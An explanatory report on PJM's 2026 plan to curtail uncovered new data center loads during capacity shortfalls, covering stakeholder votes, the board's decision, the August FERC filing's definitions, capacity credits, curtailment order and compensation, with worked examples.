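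### The votes of 30 June

On 30 June, members voted on 11 proposals about cutting power to data centers and 13 about the backstop purchase (PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026)). All 11 proposals about cutting power failed.

PJM's members belong to five sectors, and each sector counts equally regardless of how many companies it has. A proposal's score in each sector is the share of votes in favor, excluding abstentions. Its five scores must add up to about 3.33, two-thirds of the possible total. PJM's own proposal scored 1.772, according to PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2026). The table compares its scores in four of the sectors with those of three other proposals.

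| Proposal | End-use customers | Transmission owners | Generation owners | Electric distributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM staff | 0% | 20% | 79% | 6% |
| Market monitor | 94% | 0% | 13% | 69% |
| American Municipal Power | 94% | 0% | 15% | 78% |
| NRDC | 89% | 12.5% | 0% | 65% |

All 17 end-use customers voted against PJM's registry. They included nine consumer advocates as well as factory owners such as Procter & Gamble and the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs. Most generation owners voted for it, and so did Amazon's energy company and Dominion's Virginia utility. Their support makes sense because the registry would have left all data center demand in the auction, which keeps prices high for generators, and would not have forced any data center to accept cuts.

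End-use customers and most distributors preferred the monitor's plan and the one from American Municipal Power, a supplier to community-owned utilities. NRDC's plan also did well with both groups, though eight of the 17 end-use customers abstained. Customers could block a voluntary plan, but they couldn't pass an alternative, because transmission and generation owners voted overwhelmingly against all three. Even with unanimous support from the fifth sector, other suppliers, none would have scored more than 2.9.

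The backstop purchase concerned how to buy new supply, which was a separate question from whose power to cut without it. Members endorsed one of the 13 proposals, a joint plan from electric distributors and the Data Center Coalition (Howland, 2026, *PJM stakeholders advance data center backstop procurement plan*). Under this plan, data centers would sign up for the new capacity they wanted and PJM would buy that amount. PJM staff proposed buying enough to cover the region's whole shortfall, but that proposal failed and received no votes from end-use customers.

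Swett had meanwhile asked PJM to poll its members on questions that FERC had written, a step that Advanced Energy United called unprecedented. Most of the questions were about who has the authority to interrupt a data center's service, the legal weak point of the plan. The poll closed on 10 July, a month before PJM filed the plan.

### The board overrides the split

On 2 July, two days after the votes, demand reached a record 168,158 megawatts during a heat wave, about 12,000 above PJM's forecast peak for the year. PJM estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 megawatts of demand response helped it get through the day. Less than two weeks later, the capacity auction fell short for the second time in a row.

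On 27 July the board announced its decision in a letter from its chair, Paula Conboy. The board rejected the only proposal that members had endorsed, because that proposal based the purchase on voluntary sign-ups, which might not cover the shortfall. If data centers signed up for only 2,000 megawatts, PJM would buy only 2,000, even though the region was short by more than 6,000. The board decided instead that PJM would buy enough to cover the whole shortfall.

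The board also overruled its staff on cutting power to data centers. It kept the registry, which had wide support, but made it the basis for mandatory cuts. Starting in June 2027, before PJM called on demand response, distributors would have to reduce the demand of new large loads that had not brought enough capacity. The board reasoned that customers who add to a shortage should not make the grid less reliable for everyone else. E&E News reported the decision in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*.

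The board also reversed part of its January position. Demand from new large loads beyond what PJM had forecast for the July auction would stay out of the auctions for 2029/2030 and later years until those customers brought enough new supply to cover it. The board had argued in January that leaving data centers out would shift costs to existing customers, but it now argued that existing customers should not pay the higher prices that new data centers cause. Both outcomes are possible, depending on whether leaving the data centers out would bring the price below the cap. The change brought the plan closer to the non-capacity-backed load of August 2025.

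Distributors would also have to compensate data centers for the cuts. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* explains that data centers would be protecting other customers from outages, so those customers should pay them. The monitor had already dismissed that reasoning as a "pretense." The board let states decide which customers would pay, and let data centers waive the payment in keeping with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

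The board renamed the plan Interim Resource Adequacy Service because the plan did not deal with how data centers connect to the grid. In her letter, Conboy did not explain why the risk of litigation that had persuaded staff to retreat in June was now acceptable. The board divided the work much as PJM had proposed in September 2025. PJM would set the size of each area's cut, and distributors and states would choose which customers to cut.

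## August 2026: which data centers the plan covered and how they could be exempt

On 13 August, PJM filed rules with FERC that specified which customers would face early cuts and how much new supply would exempt them. The board's July decision had left both open. A data center that met PJM's definitions would have lost power before other customers in a shortage unless it covered all its demand with new supply. From the 2029/2030 delivery year, PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for most demand from data centers subject to early cuts.

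### What counted as a large load

PJM defined a large load as demand with a cumulative peak of 50 megawatts or more at a single electrical site with one or more grid connections. All affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius would count as one site. PJM estimated that 25,000 to 50,000 homes use about 50 megawatts, so the definition left out households and most businesses. The definition did not mention data centers, and a new steel mill of the same size would also have qualified.

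PJM chose much of this wording to stop developers from splitting one large data center into several small ones. Suppose a company builds three 30-megawatt data centers along the same road, each with its own grid connection. All three are below the threshold, but PJM would count them as one 90-megawatt site. PJM added the word "electrical" so that facilities that operate as one would count as one, however the owner had wired them. It borrowed the one-mile test from FERC's rules for small power producers, under which facilities within a mile of each other count as a single site and the owner cannot argue otherwise.

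The test still left gaps. Two rival companies with 40-megawatt data centers on neighboring lots would both have been exempt, although together they would need as much power as one 80-megawatt site. PJM said it would keep studying clusters of unaffiliated customers. A single company could also have stayed exempt by building its data centers a little over a mile apart, though the extra land and grid connections might have cost more than the exemption was worth.

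FERC had suggested a definition in its June order on large loads and invited PJM to propose a different one. PJM kept the threshold but widened the definition in several ways.

| | FERC's suggestion | PJM's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 50 MW or more | 50 MW or more, adding affiliated facilities together |
| Site | One site with one or more grid connections | The same, with a one-mile radius for affiliated facilities |
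| Customers | New commercial or industrial customers | Any end-use demand, existing or new |
| Voltage | Above 69 kilovolts | Any |
| Data centers beside power plants | Left out | Included |

PJM saw no need for FERC's voltage limit in a rule about supply shortages. The limit makes sense for questions about power lines, because the same data center can strain a low-voltage line more than a high-voltage one. PJM included data centers located next to power plants because it had written separate provisions for customers with their own generation. It defined a large load as an amount of demand rather than a customer because it planned to tell distributors how many megawatts to cut without naming specific customers.

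FERC seemed fairly likely to accept the plan's 50-megawatt threshold. In June, it had accepted the same threshold in a related PJM rule about customers who subtract their on-site generation from the demand on which they pay transmission charges. Blank Rome reported that FERC thought this threshold addressed its concerns about adequate supply without being too restrictive.

### The 1 June 2027 line

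Only new large loads would face early cuts, and the plan defined these as large loads that entered service after 1 June 2027. That date is the start of the first delivery year for which PJM's auction fell short. A data center that opened in May 2027 would be exempt.

Growth at a smaller site could also count as new. If a 40-megawatt data center added 30 megawatts in 2028, the site would pass the threshold and the additional 30 megawatts would be a new large load. The original 40 would not. (Read literally, the clause covers any growth at a site below 50 megawatts, even if the site stays below it, but PJM almost certainly did not mean that.)

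The wording is less clear about a site that was already large. If a 60-megawatt data center added 300 megawatts in 2029, the expansion seems to be exempt, because the clause on growth applies only to sites that were not large before. But PJM also stressed that a "load" is a quantity of demand, and it wanted a separate opening date for each stage of a site, so it could have treated the 300 megawatts as a new large load. This could have mattered a great deal, because data centers often open in stages.

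The date also meant the plan would start small, because few data centers would have counted as new by the summer of 2027. The December auction fell 6,623 megawatts short for 2027/2028, and cutting power to all of those data centers could have made up only a small part of a shortage that size. The plan would have become more useful as more uncovered data centers opened.

New large loads would also have been exempt in areas where the utility arranges its own capacity outside the auction. PJM reasoned that these utilities are already responsible for supplying all their customers. To stop them from drawing existing plants out of the auction, PJM proposed barring them from serving new large loads with more existing generation than they had owned or contracted before 1 June 2027.

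### The registry

To apply these definitions, PJM proposed a registry of existing and new large loads. Load-serving entities would have to report the sites they serve. Distributors and transmission owners would help PJM check the information, and PJM could also consult the data center.

Each entry would show the site's location, its peak demand, the date each stage entered service and any schedule for further growth. It would also list the site's own new capacity, its share of the backstop purchase, and its backup generators, including their fuel and permit limits. Load-serving entities had until 1 March 2027 to report sites due to be in service before June, and would have to report later sites before they opened.

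State regulators, distributors, transmission owners, load-serving entities, the market monitor and FERC could see the registry, subject to confidentiality rules. The public would see only totals for each distributor's area. PJM planned to give each site a random identifier so that a power plant owner could link the plant's capacity to a data center without revealing the data center's name to everyone else.

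The registry was the most popular part of the plan. In the July poll of PJM's members, 82% of the 66 respondents agreed that registration was necessary. But the question was about making data centers pay for the new capacity they need, so the result is weak evidence about support for cutting their power.

A data center that underreported its peak demand would need less new capacity to be exempt. PJM acknowledged that false figures could distort its calculations and cited past cases in which FERC's enforcement staff pursued companies over false demand figures in demand response programs. Penalties can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day. These penalties should deter lies but do less to prevent honest overestimates and underestimates, which are common before a data center opens.

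### What counted as own new capacity

Under the plan's basic duty, a load-serving entity would have to line up new generation or storage at least equal to the peak demand of its new large loads, or accept that PJM might order cuts to those loads before calling on demand response. PJM wrote this duty, like the registry, so that FERC could approve it even if it rejected the rest of the plan. PJM cited a similar arrangement at the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for another region, where large loads can connect early if they accept interruptions until enough supply or transmission is ready.

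Under "Bring Your Own New Capacity," a data center would not have to build a power plant or have one on its land. PJM defined own new capacity as megawatts of accredited capacity. A data center could combine capacity from a gas plant in Ohio and a battery in New Jersey, and one large plant could cover several data centers, as long as no one counted the same megawatt twice.

The capacity would have to come from one of these sources:

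- a newly built plant or storage facility, including one that takes over the grid connection rights of a plant that had closed or announced its closure by 10 April 2026
- an upgrade that increases both an existing plant's installed capacity and its right to deliver power to the grid
- new equipment that uses spare room on an existing plant's grid connection
- a plant that closed before 10 April 2026 and returns to service
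- extra capacity from switching an existing plant to a more efficient fuel
- demand response, or groups of small generators and batteries, at sites that had not provided capacity or similar reductions through the 2026/2027 delivery year

The April date would stop an owner from closing a working plant and reopening it as a new one. Without the rule on upgrades, a plant could gain accredited capacity from a change in PJM's accounting, as many did before the July 2026 auction, and its owner could sell the increase to a data center as new supply.

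A data center could use the demand response option by signing up to cut its own demand when PJM called, and those megawatts would count as its own new capacity. It would then lose power with other demand response customers rather than just before them, and would earn the auction price all year for being available. In exchange, it would have to accept an unlimited number of cuts each year for ten years. A data center with enough backup generators and suitable permits might have found this much easier than paying for a power plant.

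PJM also let data centers qualify for an exemption with some capacity it had already bought. New plants that first sold capacity in the auction for 2027/2028 or 2028/2029 would count, because their owners could not have known about the rule in time. This was fair to the owners but weakened the plan, because the region was short in both auctions even with those plants counted. A data center that signed a contract with one of them would escape early cuts without adding to the region's supply.

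### Does it matter where the new plant is?

A data center in Virginia could have covered its demand with a plant in Illinois. That plant would help the region as a whole, but power lines limit how much electricity can reach Virginia when supply is tight.

PJM already allows for this in its auctions by drawing separate demand curves for areas that may have trouble importing enough power, including 17 for the 2029/2030 auction. According to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), both Dominion's territory, mostly in Virginia, and the Chicago area cannot import enough capacity to meet their projected needs in certain emergencies. The Chicago area's import limit fell by 68% from the previous auction, partly because of data center growth.

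Under the August plan, PJM would include a data center's demand in its area's demand curve only if the new capacity was in the same area. It did not apply that test when deciding who was exempt from early cuts, so the Virginia data center would have been fully exempt even if a bottleneck kept its Illinois plant's power from reaching it. Ignoring location for exemptions made new capacity easier to find but left customers in the areas with the most data centers somewhat worse off.

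### The ten-year commitment

Once a data center had found new capacity, the load-serving entity or distributor would normally report the arrangement to PJM, though PJM could also accept a report from the data center or others. The owner of the capacity would then have to certify that the arrangement existed and promise to follow PJM's rules. PJM would check that the capacity was new and that nobody else had claimed it.

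The owner would have to offer the capacity in PJM's auctions at $0 for ten consecutive delivery years, which would guarantee that it sold. The owner would still receive the auction price, like every other seller, plus whatever the data center had agreed to pay. PJM argued that because the owner had already committed to provide the capacity, selling it in the auction would add no cost for the offer to recover.

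During those ten years, the owner could not sell the capacity outside PJM. Otherwise an owner could use a plant to exempt a data center in Ohio and then sell the plant's capacity to a neighboring region at a higher price. PJM would still be buying capacity for the data center, and its other customers would have to help replace the capacity sold elsewhere.

The owner could not move the capacity from one data center to another unless the original site closed permanently. PJM did not want to track frequent trades or leave data centers rushing to find replacements. It made an exception for demand response, whose seller could substitute other new capacity for the rest of the ten years. A data center could therefore start with demand response and switch to a gas plant once the plant was ready. The replacement would have to begin when the old arrangement ended, and the original demand response could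 never again count as own new capacity.

These rules put more of the risk on the plant's owner than on the data center. If the plant was unavailable in a given year, the owner would pay PJM's usual penalties. The data center would apparently stay exempt, because PJM described the credit as permanent and the credit's formula did not adjust for a plant that failed to deliver. This would have made contracts simpler and easier to finance, but other customers could have had to share power cuts with a data center whose plant was unavailable.

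The first deadline also left little time. The main auction for 2029/2030 was scheduled to start on 9 December 2026, and load-serving entities would have to report arrangements at least 50 days before then, by 20 October, for the arrangements to count in it. PJM had asked for the rules to take effect on 12 October, only eight days before the deadline. Arrangements reported later could still count for that delivery year if they met the deadline for one of the smaller auctions.

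### Working out the uncovered megawatts

A data center with some new capacity would be exempt only in part. PJM would start with the site's registered peak demand, then subtract the demand that its new capacity could cover. To find that amount, it would divide the accredited capacity by the Forecast Pool Requirement, the same factor it uses to turn the region's peak demand into its reliability requirement:

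*uncovered load = peak demand − (accredited new capacity ÷ Forecast Pool Requirement)*

For 2029/2030, PJM forecast a peak of 171,916 megawatts and set a reliability requirement of 158,712 megawatts. Dividing the requirement by the peak gives a factor of about 0.923. If a site has a peak demand of 300 megawatts and 200 megawatts of accredited new capacity, that capacity covers about 217 megawatts of demand (200 divided by 0.923), leaving about 83 megawatts uncovered.

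The 200 megawatts of capacity can cover 217 megawatts of demand, even with reserves, because the factor accounts for both the reserve margin and the difference between installed and accredited capacity. For 2027/2028, PJM (2025) calculated that the region needed installed capacity 20% above its peak demand, and that an average megawatt of installed capacity was worth 0.7717 megawatts after accreditation. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.7717 gives 0.926, so the region needed 0.926 megawatts of accredited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, including reserves.

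PJM would not add a further reserve margin to the site's need. To cover all 300 megawatts, the site would need about 277 megawatts of accredited capacity. A plant accredited at 76%, the figure PJM uses for its reference plant in 2029/2030, would need about 364 megawatts of installed capacity to supply that.

The uncovered amount depends slightly on when the new capacity first sells in an auction, because PJM would use that year's factor. The figures in PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) give a factor of about 0.940, which would leave 87 megawatts of the example site uncovered instead of 83.

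The draft rules were confusing on this point. PJM called the result of the division the "installed capacity equivalent" of the new supply, but converting accredited capacity to installed capacity normally means dividing by about 0.77, which would leave only about 41 megawatts uncovered. Another sentence, read literally, would have exempted a data center that brought no new capacity. PJM's explanation and formula make the intended meaning clear, but PJM would have needed to fix the wording.

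A data center could also get credit from the backstop purchase, PJM's planned one-time purchase of new capacity. PJM would divide this capacity among distributors' areas in the same proportions as its cost, based on expected growth in demand. Each distributor would choose how to share its portion among new large loads. If a distributor did not choose by 1 April, PJM would divide its portion proportionally among those loads. With 50 megawatts of accredited capacity from this source, the example site would have 29 megawatts uncovered instead of 83. PJM would recalculate these shares each year from 2028/2029 through 2042/2043, so this credit would be less certain than a contract with a plant.

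PJM would then limit early cuts across the region to the total uncovered load or the region's capacity shortfall, whichever was smaller. If the shortfall was smaller, PJM would divide it among distributors in proportion to the uncovered load in their areas. For example, if the region had 4,000 megawatts of uncovered load and a shortfall of 3,000, a distributor with 1,000 megawatts of uncovered load would have to be ready to cut 750.

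To convert the regional shortfall, PJM would divide it by average accreditation instead of the Forecast Pool Requirement, the factor it would use for individual sites. For the 6,623-megawatt shortfall from the December 2025 auction, this would give 8,582 megawatts, roughly the installed capacity the region lacks. Using the Forecast Pool Requirement would give 7,152 megawatts, the demand the region cannot serve to its normal standard. Once enough uncovered data centers had opened, PJM's method would have exposed about 20% more of their demand to early cuts than the shortfall seems to justify.

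### Leaving uncovered demand out of the auction

The filing also put into effect the board's decision to leave uncovered new large loads out of the auction demand curve starting in 2029/2030. PJM would leave them out even in years when the region had enough capacity and no data center faced early cuts.

The exclusion would apply only to growth beyond the forecast for the July 2026 auction, since PJM had already bought capacity based on that forecast. Suppose PJM expected 10,000 megawatts of new large loads in 2029/2030, and the July forecast had included 6,000. If 1,500 of the remaining 4,000 megawatts had new capacity, PJM would exclude the other 2,500. It would multiply that amount by 0.923 and so lower its capacity target by about 2,300 megawatts. The 6,000 megawatts in the July forecast would stay in the auction and continue to affect prices, whether or not those loads brought new capacity.

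Leaving uncovered new large loads out of the requirement would probably not have lowered prices in the next auction. Forecast peak demand for 2029/2030 was 5,963 megawatts higher than for the year before. If supply stayed at its July level, the region would be about 9,500 megawatts short of its requirement. Even if those loads accounted for all the growth, leaving them out would lower the requirement by only about 5,500 megawatts. The region would still be about 4,000 megawatts short, so the price would most likely remain at that year's cap of $337.83 per megawatt-day.

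Other customers would benefit later. As new plants opened, supply could reach the smaller target sooner than the full one, and prices would start to fall. But lower prices would also weaken the incentive to build more plants for the auction. PJM was relying on data centers' own contracts to provide that incentive instead.

### Would covered data centers leave prices unchanged?

Once a data center had new capacity, PJM would put the demand covered by that capacity back into the auction. The capacity would enter the same auction at $0. PJM described the result as "effectively price-neutral" for everyone else because supply and demand would rise together.

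In the invented region from earlier, a data center that raised the requirement by 200 megawatts doubled the price from $150 to $300. If the data center also brings 200 megawatts of accredited capacity, which the owner offers at $0, the price stays at $150. The demand curve still moves 200 megawatts to the right, but all the other offers move by the same amount because the new capacity sells first. Existing customers pay about $156,000 a day, almost the same as the $157,500 they paid before the data center arrived.

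Under PJM's formula, a 300-megawatt data center adds about 277 megawatts to the 2029/2030 requirement and needs the same amount of accredited capacity to be fully covered. If the region was already short, adding a fully covered data center would leave the shortage unchanged.

The claim is therefore sound for the simplest case, in which a data center and its new supply enter the auction together at full size. PJM's other rules would sometimes upset the balance:

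- **Growth in stages.** A data center could bring all its new capacity at the start, before it needed all the power. The extra supply might lower prices at first, but they would rise again as the data center grew.
- **Capacity already in the auction.** If a new data center signed up a plant that PJM had bought capacity from before, its demand would be new to the auction but the supply would not. Prices could rise. PJM's explanation limited this exception to auctions through 2028/2029, but the draft rules also included 2029/2030.
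- **Changes in accreditation.** PJM would fix the data center's credit in the first year, although the plant's accreditation could change later. The accreditation of PJM's reference plant fell from 79% for 2028/2029 to 76% for 2029/2030. For a 300-megawatt data center, that would leave its plant about 6 megawatts short of its need in the second year, even after PJM adjusted the requirement.
- **The end of the commitment.** After ten years, the owner could seek to sell the capacity outside PJM, while the data center's demand would remain in the auction.

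Most of these effects would be small for a single site. The exemption for capacity already in the auction was potentially the most costly, because it let data centers return to the demand curve without adding supply. However, recent auctions had attracted so few new plants that the exemption could not have covered many data centers.

### When the rules would stop applying

PJM called the service interim but gave it no end date. The rules would go dormant after three consecutive delivery years in which PJM had bought enough capacity to meet its reliability requirement. PJM would check this after the last of the smaller auctions for each year. Meeting the requirement for a single year would suspend early cuts for that year only.

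After three good years, all loads then classed as new large loads would lose that label and could no longer face early cuts, even if they had never brought any new capacity. Plants that had promised ten years of $0 offers would no longer have to make them and could seek permission to sell outside PJM. The registry would continue.

If the region became short again, PJM would restart the rules with a new date. In PJM's example, the region has enough capacity from 2033/2034 through 2035/2036 but falls short in 2036/2037. Only large loads that entered service after 1 June 2036 would then count as new. A data center that opened in 2028 without its own supply would be at risk of early cuts for several years, then permanently exempt from them.

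Data centers might therefore have had some reason to wait instead of buying capacity, but the wait could have been long. Both auctions held so far for the years the plan covered had fallen short. Unless PJM made up those shortfalls in its smaller auctions, the earliest possible three years in a row without a shortfall would be 2029/2030 through 2031/2032.

Leaving uncovered demand out of the auction would also make that run of good years harder to achieve. PJM would try to buy less capacity, but the test for a good year would apparently still use the full requirement, including the uncovered demand. If PJM left out 2,300 megawatts and bought exactly its lower target, it would fall 2,300 megawatts short on the test. The region could pass only if data centers covered more of their demand or if capacity became cheap enough for PJM to buy a surplus. Once the rules went dormant, the excluded demand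 would return to the auction all at once, and other customers could then face the price increase PJM had been trying to spare them.

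## August 2026: what the plan would have done during a shortage

PJM could not have used the interim service before 1 June 2027. By then it would have set a ceiling on how much power it could order each distributor to cut at any time during the year. A distributor with a ceiling of 750 megawatts might have gone the whole year without being ordered to cut anything, because PJM could have ordered cuts only on a day with a shortage.

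On such a day, PJM would have told each distributor how many megawatts to cut, and the distributor would have chosen the customers under its state's rules. PJM would not have switched off individual data centers itself, although headlines about a plan to cut power to data centers gave that impression. So did PJM's fact sheet, which described certain new large loads losing power before other customers.

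### What would have triggered a cut

Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, described two kinds of trigger in testimony that PJM filed with the plan. The first was too little supply, across the region or in one zone, for PJM to maintain its required reserves. This could happen if several power plants broke down during a heat wave.

The second was an overloaded power line. Some lines carry so much power between areas that overloading them could collapse the voltage across a wide region or start a chain of outages. Pilong gave the example of a line in West Virginia that carries power toward Dominion's territory. If that line neared its limit, PJM would call for cuts only in areas where lower demand would reduce the load on the line.

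PJM's decision to ignore location when granting exemptions could have limited its options in a local shortage. If every new data center in Virginia had covered its demand with plants in Illinois, PJM would have had no data centers on interim service to cut in Virginia, even if the lines into the state were overloaded.

The draft rules would have let operators act before reserves ran short, once they determined that supply "may not be sufficient." Operators would normally have first run every power plant available through the market and relied on customers who cut their use when prices are high. They would then have worked through the following groups.

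| Order | Who would lose power from the grid | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyers outside PJM | PJM cancels exports sold as interruptible |
| 2 | Users of new interruptible transmission services | PJM limits what they draw from the grid |
| 3 | New large loads with uncovered demand, if distributors choose them | Distributors carry out the interim service |
| 4 | Pre-emergency demand response customers | They cut demand under contract |
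| 5 | Emergency demand response customers | They cut demand under contract |
| 6 | Older data centers with backup generators | They switch to backup under a federal emergency order |
| 7 | Homes and other businesses | Distributors order outages |

The interruptible services in the second row are mainly for data centers beside power plants, and PJM doesn't expect to have them fully in place until June 2029. Until then, new large loads would probably have been the first customers inside PJM to face mandatory cuts.

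The interim service and pre-emergency demand response are both used at alert level 1, while outages come at level 3. So new data centers could have lost grid power on days when no household was close to losing it. On 2 July 2026, for example, PJM got through record demand with the help of 5,000 to 6,000 megawatts of demand response. If the plan had been in force that day, uncovered data centers would probably have lost grid power first, and the factories and stores in demand response would have benefited most.

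The order was not binding, and Pilong said operators could still change it. If a sudden failure had forced PJM to order outages immediately, the interim service might have played no part.

### How much warning, and for how long

If PJM expected a shortage, it would issue an Interim Resource Adequacy Service Alert the day before. This alert would go out before or together with PJM's existing alert that it may need every available generator. It would tell distributors and data centers to prepare for a cut of any size up to the ceiling, but nobody would have to cut anything yet.

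PJM could also order a cut without an alert, since it can't forecast every breakdown. Neither the draft rules nor Pilong's testimony set a minimum notice for the cut itself. PJM planned to work out the details with its members and put them in its emergency manual. Demand response customers know they will get 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice. A data center choosing in August 2026 between paying for a power plant and accepting the interim service could not have known whether it would have two hours to respond or ten minutes.

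The plan set no limit on the length of a cut or the number of cuts in a year. Year-round demand response has no limit on the number of cuts either, but it applies only from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. in the warmer months and from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. in the colder ones. PJM could have called on the interim service at any hour. The board said in January that it expected cuts to be rare and short, but the draft rules did not require them to be.

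PJM would end the cut by canceling its instruction. In one of Pilong's examples, PJM orders an interim service cut, finds that it isn't enough, and adds demand response. Once the emergency has passed, it cancels both "when appropriate." Operators could release either group first, so data centers that lost power first would not necessarily get it back last.

### An example with two distributors

Suppose a region has two distributors, Lakeside with 3,000 megawatts of uncovered load and Ridgeway with 1,000. The region's capacity shortfall for the year, after PJM's conversion, is 3,600 megawatts. Because that is less than the total uncovered load of 4,000 megawatts, the two distributors' ceilings add up to 3,600. Lakeside has three-quarters of the uncovered load, so its ceiling is 2,700 megawatts, and Ridgeway's is 900.

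| Megawatts | Lakeside | Ridgeway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered load | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Ceiling for the year | 2,700 | 900 | 3,600 |
| Cut at 3 p.m. | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Cut at 5 p.m. | 2,700 | 900 | 3,600 |

On a hot afternoon, PJM expects to be 2,000 megawatts short of what it needs to serve customers and keep its reserves. At 3 p.m. it tells Lakeside to cut 1,500 megawatts and Ridgeway to cut 500, in proportion to their ceilings. By 5 p.m. a large power plant has failed, more people have come home and turned on their air conditioning, and the shortage has grown to 5,000 megawatts. PJM raises both cuts to their ceilings, which provides 3,600 megawatts, and calls on demand response for the other 1,400.

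At that point, 400 megawatts of uncovered load could still be running while demand response customers shut down. The ceiling depends on the capacity shortfall that PJM calculated before the year began, and it doesn't rise if conditions on the day are worse than planned.

If the problem were an overloaded line into Lakeside's area, PJM might order Lakeside to cut 1,000 megawatts and Ridgeway to cut nothing. Lakeside's data centers would then lose more power than Ridgeway's, regardless of how much new capacity either group had brought.

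The ceilings also come from each site's registered peak demand, and a data center may be using much less than its peak when the order arrives. Suppose a 300-megawatt site has 83 megawatts uncovered and is drawing 250. It could cut 83 megawatts, down to 167, or only 33, down to the 217 megawatts that its new capacity covers. The draft rules for the service did not specify which cut would count.

### Who would choose the customers

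PJM cited a 2004 FERC decision to support letting distributors choose which customers lose power. FERC found that PJM decides where, when and how much power to cut in an emergency, but not how the distributor carries out the cut.

The draft rules were less clear about how free that choice would be. One clause required distributors to carry out PJM's instructions "among the Eligible New Large Loads" in their areas, which sounds like an order to cut only uncovered data centers. But PJM said in its explanation that states could decide which customers to cut under their own laws and definitions of a large load. PJM relied on this second reading when it argued that the plan respected the states' authority.

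Suppose Ridgeway's state lets utilities make early cuts only at sites of 100 megawatts or more. PJM would count a 60-megawatt data center when setting Ridgeway's ceiling, but Ridgeway could not cut that site first, so it would have to find those megawatts elsewhere.

A data center that had paid for new capacity could still have lost power if its state's rules ignored that capacity and cut the largest customers first. Its contract would have reduced its area's ceiling, but PJM would not have told the distributor to spare that particular site.

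### States without rules

PJM did not require any state to act. In a state without special rules for large loads, the distributor would still have had to cut the full amount, using its existing plans and contracts. Utilities wrote many of those plans for rotating outages and may have no authority to single out a data center.

In the worst case, Ridgeway would meet its 500-megawatt order by cutting off neighborhoods. Based on PJM's estimate of how much power homes use, 250,000 to 500,000 homes would lose power before PJM had called on any demand response customers, so households would be worse off than under the existing procedure. PJM clearly did not intend this, and a distributor would have had strong reasons to avoid it, including the clause about eligible new large loads, but PJM left it to the states to prohibit it.

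Some states had started work on their own rules. In a joint letter in June, Virginia's utility commission and the Data Center Coalition promised to produce model rules by 1 February 2027, four months before the interim service would begin. The rules would let utilities cut power to designated large customers, or require them to use backup generators, before ordering broader outages. PJM cited this work as evidence that its plan was compatible with the states' efforts.

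The Virginia proposal fit PJM's plan less well than PJM suggested. Under the proposal, utilities would cut large customers only after PJM had used up all its other resources, including demand response, but PJM wanted them cut before demand response. If Virginia had adopted the model rules unchanged, a distributor there could have received PJM's order before state rules allowed it to cut the data centers. Virginia has the most data centers in the region, so PJM would have needed to settle this conflict before the summer of 2027.

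### Switching to backup power

A data center could have met an order to cut its grid power by running on its own generators or batteries, which would have relieved the grid as much as turning off its computers. For example, a site told to cut 100 megawatts could have run 60 megawatts of equipment on backup power and turned off the other 40.

Environmental permits could have limited this option because the interim service comes so early in an emergency. Under the existing procedure, a federal order can let data centers exceed their permit limits, but only when outages are close. In PJM's comparison of the emergency steps, those orders applied to data centers that opened before June 2027. New ones would have had to switch to backup power much earlier, probably within their ordinary permit limits. One of the main practical questions about the plan was how many could do so.

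### What if someone refused?

National reliability standards would have required distributors to follow PJM's order, because PJM defined it as an operating instruction. One of those standards makes exceptions when the distributor physically can't comply, or when complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. PJM's agreements with its members also require them to follow its directions in an emergency.

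The exception for regulatory requirements could have caused disputes. A distributor might argue that its state's rules did not allow it to cut data centers at that stage. PJM could reply that it had only ordered a certain number of megawatts, and that the distributor could cut other customers instead. That reply would be legally convenient for PJM but would defeat the plan's purpose of cutting new data centers first.

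PJM would have had much less control over the data centers themselves. It would not have instructed them directly, and the draft rules set no penalty for a data center that ignored its distributor. The consequences would have depended on the state's rules and the data center's contract. A distributor could have disconnected the site if it had the legal right and the equipment, though this might have taken longer than an orderly switch to backup power.

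Even customers who volunteer for paid cuts often deliver less than they promised. When PJM called on demand response in summer 2025, customers delivered 67% of the installed capacity they had committed, although they had scored 103% in tests for the previous delivery year. PJM responded with a new penalty, which FERC (2026) approved in June. Data centers under the interim service would have faced no tests or PJM penalties, so it was optimistic to expect the full amount from them.

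### What data centers would have been paid

PJM used the same penalty to set the payment for the interim service. A company that has sold capacity pays the Non-Performance Charge for each megawatt it fails to deliver during certain severe emergencies. Starting in the 2028/2029 delivery year, the new penalty for demand response is half that rate when customers fail to cut their use in less severe events. Under the August plan, a data center could have received up to that half rate for cutting its use as instructed.

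PJM reasoned that a cut early in an emergency is valuable, but less so than one at the worst moment. The comparison with demand response is not very convincing. FERC approved half the charge because it would push demand response sellers to perform without punishing them too heavily, and because the less severe events might be twice as common. Those sellers had already been paid for a promise to cut their use, whereas a data center under the interim service would not have been. The
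penalty needed to make sellers keep that promise is also little guide to what a cut is worth to other customers.

PJM expressed the payment as a share of the penalty and did not give it in dollars. A cut of 100 megawatts for four hours comes to 400 megawatt-hours, so at half the rate the data center could earn as much as a seller would pay for falling 200 megawatt-hours short. If the full penalty were $3,000 per megawatt-hour, an invented round number, the payment would be:

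*100 megawatts × 4 hours × $1,500 = $600,000*

The payment for one cut would be $6,000 per megawatt. At the July 2026 auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, a megawatt of capacity costs about $118,600 a year, so the payment would return about 5% of that. PJM described the payment as a kind of discount on capacity costs. At this invented rate, the discount would be small unless cuts were frequent.

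Frequent cuts could have become expensive for whoever paid the data centers. PJM caps a capacity seller's annual penalties at one and a half times its auction revenue, or about $178,000 per megawatt at the July price, but the draft rules put no similar cap on payments to data centers.

### Who would have paid them

The distributor would have paid the data centers and recovered the money from customers in its area, and the state would have decided which customers paid. In the two-distributor example, if the 3 p.m. cuts lasted four hours and never grew, Lakeside's customers would owe up to $9 million at the invented rate and Ridgeway's up to $3 million. Both areas would benefit from the stronger grid, but Lakeside's customers would pay more because more data centers in their area had failed to bring new supply. That is an odd result for a plan meant to protect existing customers from the costs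 of data centers. A state could have avoided it by charging the data centers, but then they would largely have been paying one another.

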